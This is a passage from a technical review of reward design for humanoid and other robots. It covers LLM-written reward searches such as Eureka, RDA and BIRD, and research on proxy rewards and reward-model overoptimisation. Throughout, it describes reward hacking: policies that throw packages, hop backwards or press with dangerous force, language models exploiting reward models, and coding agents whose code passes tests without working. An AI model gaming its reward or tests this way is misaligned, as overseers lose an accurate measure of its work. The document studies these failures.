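Much of the recent work that learns gaits from comparisons uses four-legged robots. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) notes that people struggle to describe small differences between gaits in words. A language model proposes candidate gaits, and a person then narrows them down by comparing them, answering as few as four questions. The error against a known target reward was 0.223, compared with 0.455 for comparisons alone and 0.821 for the language model alone. *DAPPER* (2025) saves effort by choosing pairs of clips that people can easily tell apart.

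Some humanoid papers use "preference" to mean a list of weights that a user can change after training, for example to trade longer steps against stability. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) and *PCHC* (2026) train the Unitree G1 this way. In both papers, engineers write the reward terms instead of learning them from people's comparisons of clips.

People's judgements of humanoids are more often used to test robots than to train them. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), 50 people watched each pair of videos of a simulated humanoid and judged success and human-likeness separately. They sometimes rated a movement human-like even when they thought the robot had failed the task, so neither judgement can replace the other.

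In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) turned human judgements into a score for policies that follow recorded motion. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compared pairs of simulated clips, each up to five seconds long. A network learned to predict their choices from about 12,000 pairs, using the same preference model as Christiano and colleagues. On movements involving objects or surroundings, the tracker TWIST2 had a smaller average joint error than the tracker SONIC (0.111 against 0.128 radians) but a lower score (28 against 55 out of 100). Liu and colleagues explain that joint error misses sliding feet and badly timed contacts, which people notice.

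The score may not represent the general public's idea of natural movement. The raters were specialists who were instructed to check for falls first, then jitter, sliding feet and the consistency of the walk, and whole-body naturalness last. The network also learned from clips of the same four trackers it later scored, although the motions were different. Liu and colleagues use the score to evaluate policies, but a policy trained on it might learn movements that the network overrates.

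### What a clip leaves out

People can object to faults that no engineer listed. Anyone comparing two clips of Bora's humanoid would probably have noticed its twisted waist. Other faults develop too slowly to show in a short clip. The remaining drift in Bora's robot moves it at most 8 centimetres in two seconds, and a motor takes much longer than two seconds to overheat.

Forces are even harder to judge by eye. A robot that presses a rigid box just hard enough to hold it looks much the same as one that presses four times as hard, and a step with the right shape can still land too hard. *ROOT* (2026) searches for reward functions automatically and compares the results partly through blind human ratings. It warns that movement can look plausible without the correct contact pattern, so it uses simulator measurements alongside the ratings of its vision-language judges.

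Liu and colleagues' network avoids the problem of camera angle because its inputs are joint states and contact forces from the simulator instead of video. But its training ratings came from people who saw only video, so no rater marked down a clip because a motor was close to its torque limit. The network can learn which forces tend to accompany a bad-looking step, but engineers still need measured penalties or constraints to keep motors away from their torque limits.

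## Rewards written by language models

Language models can automate much of the trial-and-error reward tuning that engineers do by hand. The model writes the reward function as a short program from a description of the task, then revises it after each round of training.

### The loop

Most later systems build on the method of Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the robot's state and actions, but no existing reward. The search then repeats four steps:

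1. The language model writes 16 reward functions, each independently of the others.
2. PPO trains a policy on every reward function that runs without an error.
3. A task score, such as the share of attempts that succeed, ranks the policies. The search keeps the reward function behind the best one.
4. The language model receives that reward's code, with a record of how the score and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

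Each search runs for five rounds of 16 drafts and trains up to 80 policies. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task. Writing many drafts at once protects against faulty code. Even if each draft independently had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in only about one round in 65,000.

The record of each term matters because a low score alone doesn't show what caused it. If the term for reaching an object rises during training while the term for grasping it stays at zero, the language model can make the grasp easier to discover in its next draft of the reward.

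One published reward trains a robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the reward was higher when the hand stayed away from the object. The revision replaced this term with $e^{-10d}$, which is largest when the distance $d$ is zero. It also made the rotation term steeper and added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5 radians per second.

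As printed, however, the new penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.2 points just above the limit to about 0.001 points at 1.5 radians per second. The search would not reject such a term, because it evaluates a reward only by the score of the resulting policy.

### Better scores than human experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and compared its rewards with those the tasks' designers had written. They report that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka equalled or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one group and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to count ties as wins. With a curriculum, Eureka's rewards also trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen.

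The comparison gave the human-written rewards one advantage, since the researchers kept PPO settings that other people had tuned for those rewards. But Eureka had a larger advantage, because the researchers used the same task score to select its reward and to grade it, and each search could try 80 candidates against that score. The results are good evidence that a language model can find rewards that raise a given score, but they are no evidence about anything the score leaves out.

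### Why safety terms disappear

Ma and colleagues pointed out in *DrEureka* that overworking the motors often raises the score in simulation. A search that keeps the highest-scoring reward therefore favours rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty on torque.

Suppose that each draft independently has a 20% chance of omitting the torque penalty. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts omits it is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. If the robot runs faster in simulation without the penalty, the search keeps that draft, and every draft in the next round starts from its code. The selection rule can therefore remove the penalty even if the language model usually includes it.

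Ma and colleagues asked the language model in its prompt for stability, smoothness and other desirable qualities, so that it balanced safety terms against the rest of the reward from the start. They point out that adding these terms after the search would mean writing and weighting them by hand, and that a penalty large enough to dominate the reward could make the robot too cautious to move.

The running tests on a real four-legged robot, described earlier, used the resulting reward. The team also tried the method on a robot hand that had to rotate a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. The policy from the existing human design turned the cube 3.24 radians on average. The 16 policies from DrEureka averaged 4.67 radians and the best reached 9.39, but they dropped the cube after about 16 seconds on average, whereas the policy from the human design held it for the full 20. The four-legged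 robot also walked on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward, and stayed up for about 15 seconds in the laboratory and more than four minutes in outdoor runs.

The safety instruction makes the language model less likely to write unsafe rewards, but the search still keeps the reward with the highest simulated score. A reward with weak safety terms can therefore still be chosen over one with strong safety terms.

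### A model that watches the robot

Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, which can be the same for a policy that pushes a box and one that throws it. Lee and colleagues addressed this with the Reward Design Agent (RDA), which uses a vision-language model, GPT-5, to watch the trained policies.

RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a box and placing both hands on it. GPT-5 then writes the candidate rewards. After policy training, GPT-5 receives 20 images from an attempt, together with the values of the reward terms. It marks each subtask as a failure (0), a partial success (0.5) or a success (1) and explains each mark. The search keeps the reward with the highest average mark, rewords a subtask if its wording allowed unwanted behaviour, and revises the reward to correct the main failure.

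Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on two sets of tasks, using the same language model and the same amount of training for both methods. They measured success with the benchmark's test of whether the robot reached the goal, and alignment with a rating of how well videos of the robot matched the instruction.

| Tasks | Measure | RDA | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 |
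| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Four humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Four humanoid tasks | Success | 0.42 | 0.52 |

On the humanoid tasks, each method scored better on the measure closer to the one it uses for selection. With four tasks and three training runs per task, the difference in success could easily be due to chance. The difference in alignment is larger, but the ratings came from another language model, GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one inside RDA to reduce bias, but both models come from OpenAI and may share biases. No people rated the videos as a check.

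A further experiment added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on one tabletop task and one humanoid task. Continuing training from the best earlier policy raised alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35. Most of the improvement came from adding visual feedback on what the robot was doing, which raised alignment to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised alignment only to 0.84, but it raised success from 0.83 to 1.00.

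### The thrown package

On the package-pushing task, Eureka's reward produced a humanoid that threw the package, although the instruction was to keep contact with it.

Lee and colleagues' published code for the task makes throwing easy. The package is an 80-centimetre cube that weighs only about 2.6 kilograms and starts about two metres from the target. It counts as delivered, and the episode ends, when its horizontal distance from the target falls below 10 centimetres. The test doesn't check the package's height or speed, so a package flying over the target counts as delivered. It also doesn't check whether the robot maintains contact with the package, although the instructions require it.

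RDA's humanoid leaned on the package at first. It reached full success within the first two rounds, but its alignment score, initially 0.30, reached 0.68 only by the last rounds. Eureka's alignment score was 0.28. Alignment was rated from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct), and Lee and colleagues report dividing the rating by 5. That would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but some of their scores are as low as 0.07, so they probably mapped 1 to 0 and 5 to 1. On that scale, 0.30 is just above "mostly incorrect" and 0.68 is a little below "mostly correct".

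The first reward that they print for the package also repeats a mistake from the box-carrying example, in which the robot earned more by holding the box than by putting it down. Delivering the package earns 8 points once and ends the episode. The other eleven terms can together earn up to 1.1 points at every step. With the discount factor of 0.98 that the team used, a robot that earns $r$ points a step beside an undelivered package has a return of

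$$\frac{r}{1 - 0.98} = 50\,r,$$

which exceeds the return for delivering it, $8 + r$, whenever $r$ is above about 0.16.

The paper prints this reward with a log of one attempt, in which the robot pushed the package almost to the target and then crouched against it until time ran out. The terms in the log have slightly different names, so it may come from another draft. GPT-5 attributed the failure to imprecise placement and focused its next revision on hand contact. It described the robot's behaviour correctly, but the arithmetic above suggests a different cause. GPT-5 did recognise the same kind of fault in a tabletop task where an arm had to plug in a charger, noting that the reward levelled off near the socket and gave the arm little incentive to push.

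### Fourteen methods in one loop

By 2026 there were many variations on Eureka, and each team had tested its own on different tasks with different language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing them. BIRD implements 14 published methods as different settings of one program. The settings include how many rewards to write per round, what feedback to give the language model and how to choose the best reward.

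The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and each search trained 40 policies, except for one method's searches, which trained four. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards instead of only the best one, scored highest on three of the four groups of tasks, but RDA did better on the humanoid tasks. Otherwise the methods performed similarly.

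They then tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training when its return under its own reward peaked, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results instead of the full record
- ranking rewards by whether the robot completed the task
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

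Several features of Eureka, including the simulator's source code and the record of each reward term, were among the 26 choices that showed no clear benefit. The test covered nine tasks with five runs each, so it could have missed small effects, and none of the tasks used a humanoid. It also measured only benchmark scores, so it does not contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that visual feedback improves alignment.

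The researchers tested whether revising a reward brings it closer to the benchmark's own reward, which they hid from the language model. They used a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. It is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance started at about 0.2 for most methods and rose slightly over five rounds. The rewards closest to the benchmark's did not produce the best scores, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that the best reward for a learner can differ from the goal.

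The researchers then combined simple choices, starting from RDA. They tried 24 versions on four robot-arm tasks and kept the one that scored best. This version and a variant that ranks rewards by the benchmark's own measure took the top two places across all 21 tasks, and they remained the top two when the researchers excluded the tasks used for development.

They also tried a filter that rejected a reward function unless it scored an expert's movements higher than random ones. They removed the filter because it rejected none of about 600 candidates.

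### High scores without walking

In the human ratings described earlier, the two researchers rated 257 clips for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. They agreed well on completion (correlation 0.83) and less well on naturalness (0.54).

| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating of completion | Correlation |
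|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm on a table | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The raters were too generous with the assistance tasks because they often could not see whether a tool was touching its target. On the humanoid tasks, the benchmark scored robots more leniently than the raters did. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces this to HumanoidBench's reward, which multiplies terms for posture, forward speed up to 1 metre per second and low effort, so a robot cannot make up for falling over by moving fast. But a robot that stays upright and travels in the right direction satisfies these terms whichever way it faces.

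Of 67 learned humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed as they moved. To rule out the learning algorithm as the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a reward comparable to the learned policies'. The result for rocking in place is more surprising, since the reward depends on forward speed.

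The small number of raters matters less here than it would for a fine distinction, because few people would call a backwards hop a normal walk. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on humanoid tasks, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters gave every one with high confidence. The scripted policies are stronger evidence than the ratings, because anyone can check that the reward function rewards hopping.

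In one assistance task, a robot arm had to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. A policy that scored well on the benchmark's reward pressed at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward includes terms for contact force, but the return adds up rewards over 1,000 steps, so a brief, dangerous press may lower the total only slightly.

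Replacing human raters with a vision-language model does not solve the problem. On poor policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about as much as the human ratings did. On high-scoring policies, its average difference almost doubled, to about 0.42, while the human figure stayed near 0.23. A search that relies on the model therefore gets less reliable ratings as its policies improve, although the benchmark itself may overrate some of the high-scoring policies. Some camera views completely hid the outcome, but the model still scored those clips until a person noticed and had them filmed again.

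### Does a stronger search widen the gap?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesises that better search will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The paper argues that language models optimise a given score aggressively, while task descriptions usually leave out how the robot should move.

A search that tries more rewards is more likely to find an exploit that scores higher than any ordinary walk. If one reward in 50 leads to such an exploit, the chance of finding one is 15% with 8 rewards, 55% with 40, and nearly 100% with 400. If the exploit only scores the same as walking properly, a wider search does not favor it. The scripted hop and the rocking earned a reward comparable to that of the learned policies, but those policies did not walk naturally either, so the experiment does not show whether a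 good walk would have scored higher.

The ratings do not yet show a widening gap between benchmark score and naturalness. Across all the rated tasks, clips with higher scores tended to look more natural (correlation 0.47). Of the 75 clips in which raters considered the task largely complete, 11 were rated low for naturalness. The humanoid clips looked unnatural at almost every score, including the low ones, which suggests that most of those policies had not learned to walk. A direct test would select rewards by score alone, increase the number of candidates and track how people rate the resulting motion. Neither this study nor the one by Lee and colleagues did this.

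The second half of the hypothesis has some support. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of candidates in each round of RDA from one to eight, success rose from 0.20 to 1.00 and alignment from 0.46 to 0.84. RDA selects rewards based on a judgement about behaviour, so a wider search improved both. However, the alignment rating comes from a language model and measures whether the robot followed the instruction, which is not quite the same as moving naturally.

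A naturalness score in the objective would be another proxy that a search could exploit, and neither people nor models rate naturalness very consistently. For walking, a discriminator trained on recorded human motion is an obvious candidate for measuring it, but the 30 choices in BIRD do not include one. The original REvolve ranks rewards by people's preferences between videos. BIRD ran an automated version that used the benchmark's measure instead, so it did not test whether human judgements improve naturalness.

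People could review the policies in a search without adding much time. If each of the 40 policies in a search produced three 20-second clips, a person could watch them all in 40 minutes, while Lee and colleagues report that one humanoid search takes 240 to 360 hours of computing on a graphics processor. The reviewer would immediately reject a policy that throws a package or hops backwards, but could easily miss one that presses with 3 kilonewtons of force.

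## What robot rewards show about reward design in general

A robot's reward can leave out how hard its hand presses, and any computable objective leaves something out, whether a robot, a recommendation system or a chatbot learns from it. Researchers in AI safety have built a general argument on this observation:

1. A reward omits some things that its designers care about.
2. Optimisation pushes the omitted things to extremes whenever this raises the reward even slightly.
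3. Stronger optimisation finds more such openings.
4. A fixed reward therefore becomes a worse guide as learners improve.

Robot rewards clearly omit things. The rest of the argument needs more support. Humanoid robots provide some evidence for it and an apparent counterexample.

### What happens to the things a reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a simplified world with several attributes, where people want more of each one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. A robot changes this world to maximise a reward that depends on only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise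 a rewarded attribute and get more reward.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

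| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The reward rises throughout, while the true value peaks and then falls. The last step adds only 0.14 to the reward and lowers the true value by almost 2 points.

If the attributes a reward omits can fall far enough, the loss has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for worlds in which a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. A robot's body often limits how far an omitted attribute can fall. The unrewarded waist of Bora's humanoid could twist no further than its mechanical stop, but contact force can reach a much worse extreme.

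The model also assumes that rewarded and omitted attributes always compete eventually. But Digit's arm swing turned out well without being rewarded, perhaps because it saved energy, which the reward did cover. Optimizing the rewarded quantities also changes the omitted ones, sometimes in the way people want.

Rewarding the wrong thing can do as much harm as leaving something out of the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can earn a large reward $M$ at a final goal and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The true reward at an intermediate goal is −1 per step. If the designers' proxy reward there is $M/20$ instead, the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the intermediate goal, much like the robot that earned more by holding a box than by putting it down.

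### Whether stronger learners exploit rewards more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave learners of different strengths the same flawed rewards. They wrote nine of these proxy rewards across four simulations and paired each with a true reward that the learner never received. They varied strength mainly by increasing the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

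| Simulation | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Response to COVID-19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled a few cars joining a highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars made no progress. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, so extending the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted it.

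The count of five harmful proxies depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. The three traffic failures are harder to dispute than the insulin and COVID-19 failures. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, so the larger network counted as failing when it spent more on insulin to keep the patient safer. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. In the COVID-19 task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it lost true reward because early restrictions are unpopular.

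Larger networks did no harm with four of the proxy rewards. One proxy, in the game Riverraid, rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. A few agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Better algorithms have had mixed effects on robots too. A faster algorithm made the Unitree G1's arms jerky, while stronger algorithms gave a simulated sprinter a better stride.

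Pan and colleagues also checked how well the harmful proxies correlated with the true reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even for the policies that exploited the proxy. A designer who compared the two rewards on ordinary behaviour would have seen little cause for concern.

### How far a learned reward can be trusted

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how the true reward changes as a language model is optimised against a learned approximation of it. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of people to choose the better of two answers written by a language model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked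 the language model's gold score.

They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was

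$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. With best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-$n$ formula came from data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

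Random errors in the reward model cannot by themselves explain the fall in the gold reward. If the predicted reward were the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, half of any predicted gain would be real on average, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than predicted but never fall. Some errors must therefore grow as optimisation finds more unusual answers.

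Gao and colleagues' experiment only partly supports the claim that stronger learners exploit more. They compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between predicted and gold scores was almost the same. Optimising past the peak lowered the gold score, but using a larger model did not make this worse, at least between these two sizes. A penalty on KL divergence didn't help, since it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

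Some methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, so dropping the explicit reward model does not remove the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

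$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward between answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Optimising past that point brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the reward model.

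Because of the logarithm, even a large increase in data helps only a little. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. They reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a language model, so the test does not cover everything that reinforcement learning might find.

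### Staying close to a trusted policy

These results suggest limiting how far a policy may move from one that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* gives a condition under which this guarantees an improvement. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on the trusted policy's behaviour. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be a new policy's gains over the trusted policy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. Then

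$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the trusted one rarely goes. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true gain is at least 0.5. With $\chi^2 = 4$, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

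Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed proxy rewards with a penalty on $\chi^2$. They compared it with the more usual penalty, which measures only how differently the two policies act in each state and ignores which states they reach. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
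|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Response to COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The insulin task shows why the states matter. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely differs from the trusted policy, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty weight for each method, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. An engineer who didn't know the true reward would have to choose the weight from the formula or by watching the results.

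They estimate the divergence with a discriminator network, similar to the one AMP uses to assess whether movement resembles a recording. Recorded human motion can therefore be used in place of a trusted humanoid policy if nobody has trained one yet, with the same risk of restricting running or jumping.

### Why humanoids walk well anyway

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To avoid this, designers would have to convey an impractical amount of information about what they want. In one of the paper's examples, a humanoid with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent humanoid that maximised a randomly chosen reward would rearrange the world to increase that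 reward.

The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy in it, which no PPO-trained robot does. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective.

Humanoid robots provide a concrete example of that objection. Seo and colleagues' nine-term reward has no terms for noise, heat or bystanders, yet two robots trained with it learned to walk over rough ground. If omissions were as dangerous as the general argument suggests, such rewards should not work.

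One explanation is that robot engineers can easily find out what their rewards omit. People can see most bad gaits at a glance, as the raters of the BIRD clips did, although they miss slow faults such as overheating.

Retraining is also fast. A walking policy trains on one machine in minutes or hours, although harder skills can take a week of revisions. An engineer can still try several rewards in the time it takes to try one in other fields.

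PPO never collects data from the physical robot, so running a trained policy on it provides an independent test. This test exposed the faulty motor models in Hwangbo and colleagues' simulator. The test becomes less independent if a team runs many policies on the robot and keeps the best.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows why this cycle works. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level $s$ has sensitivity $1/(2s)$, so raising the lowest attributes adds the most value for the resources used. Rewarding revenue and engagement therefore raises total value at first, when they are at 1 and the other two attributes are at 7. Total value peaks at 20 when all four reach 5, and a person who checks then can stop the system before the value falls.

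Regular updates of this kind provably keep improving the true value until the most important attributes matter equally, provided that the robot never wastes resources and the world changes little between checks. If the robot can waste resources, switching it off at once is the safest choice in the worst case.

Good humanoid walking is compatible with the argument about fixed rewards because engineers keep changing the rewards they use. But it refutes the stronger claim that an imperfect reward cannot produce good behaviour.

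### Language models rewarded by tests or graders

Developers train language models on similar proxies. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent whose reward might be based on how many unit tests its code passes, on human preferences, or on several such sources combined. Unit tests are small programs that each check one behaviour of the code. The conditions that help robot engineers only partly hold for language models.

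When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised a language model against a small reward model without any penalty, its score from a larger reward model fell from 16.37 to 9.16, below its starting point. Models over-optimised in this way eventually write nonsense, which any reader notices. Failures in a long program are harder to notice. A program that handles only the test inputs is logged as a success, as Bora's twisted waist was, and somebody has to read the code to find the problem.

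Correcting the reward can be slow too. A roboticist adds a term for the waist and trains again overnight. A developer who relies on human comparisons is subject to the logarithm in Aouad and colleagues' formula, although a specific fault may need only a new rule or test. Some mistakes are too harmful to learn from by repetition. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, with a reward based on outages and simulation tests. A utility cannot allow repeated blackouts the way a robotics team can let a robot fall a hundred times.

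An independent test is the hardest condition to meet. Gao and colleagues could find where the true score peaked only because they kept the gold model out of training. Hidden tests can do this job for code, but if the same people write the hidden and visible tests, both may miss the same faults. Testing a robot on a real floor includes the physics that the simulator's developers left out. A better grader cannot permanently replace an independent test. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward, but did not train their language model on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it as well.

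None of these experiments rewarded a language model for passing tests, so the curves may look different for coding agents. The comparison still suggests that developers should put effort into graders that are not used in training and into having people read a sample of the work.

### Ranking trajectories before training

Designers can find some faults in a reward before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight checks, one of which needs only a few hand-picked trajectories, or records of what the vehicle did over an episode. If people agree that one trajectory is better than another, it should have the higher return. The paper reviewed 19 published driving rewards, and most or all of them failed each of the first three checks. Thirteen rewarded driving habits instead of outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from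 an unpredictable pedestrian.

The same check works for walking. Take a simple reward

$$r = e^{-(v_{\text{cmd}} - v)^2/0.25} + 0.5 - c,$$

with an alive bonus of 0.5 and a total penalty $c$ for effort and jerkiness. Suppose that $c$ is 0.4 for walking and 0.05 for standing or creeping. With a discount factor of 0.99, steady behaviour has a return of 100 times its reward per step.

| Command | Trajectory people favour | Return | Alternative | Return |
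|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | Walks at 1 m/s | 110 | Stands still | 47 |
| 0.3 m/s | Walks at 0.3 m/s | 110 | Stands still | 115 |
| 0 | Stands still | 145 | Creeps at 0.1 m/s | 141 |
| 1 m/s | Walks with a straight waist | 110 | Walks with the waist at its limit | 110 |
| 1 m/s | Stands still | 47 | Walks for two seconds, then falls | 70 |

The reward passes the first comparison easily, but a slight gain in balance could erase its margin on the third. At slow speeds, it ranks standing above walking. Narrowing the velocity curve by replacing 0.25 with 0.0625 corrects that ranking by lowering the return for standing at the slow command to 69. The reward also scores the two waists the same, so the waist needs its own term.

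People might disagree about the last row, but a team with one expensive robot would probably want it to stand. The row is also relevant to another of the study's checks, which measures how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Under this reward, walking for about 1.1 seconds and then falling earns as much as standing safely forever. To make the two-second walk no better than standing, the designers would have to subtract about 63 points for a fall, and that penalty might discourage the robot from trying to walk.

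The result depends on which trajectories people include. Comparing an expert with random movement is too easy a test, and the BIRD researchers dropped a filter of that kind. Pan and colleagues found that policies exploited proxy rewards even where the proxy and true reward agreed on most behaviour, so the list should include strange trajectories, such as a scripted backwards hop. Trajectories from failed policies are also useful. CARD, one of the automated methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, stores trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether each new reward ranks the successes above the failures before training with it.
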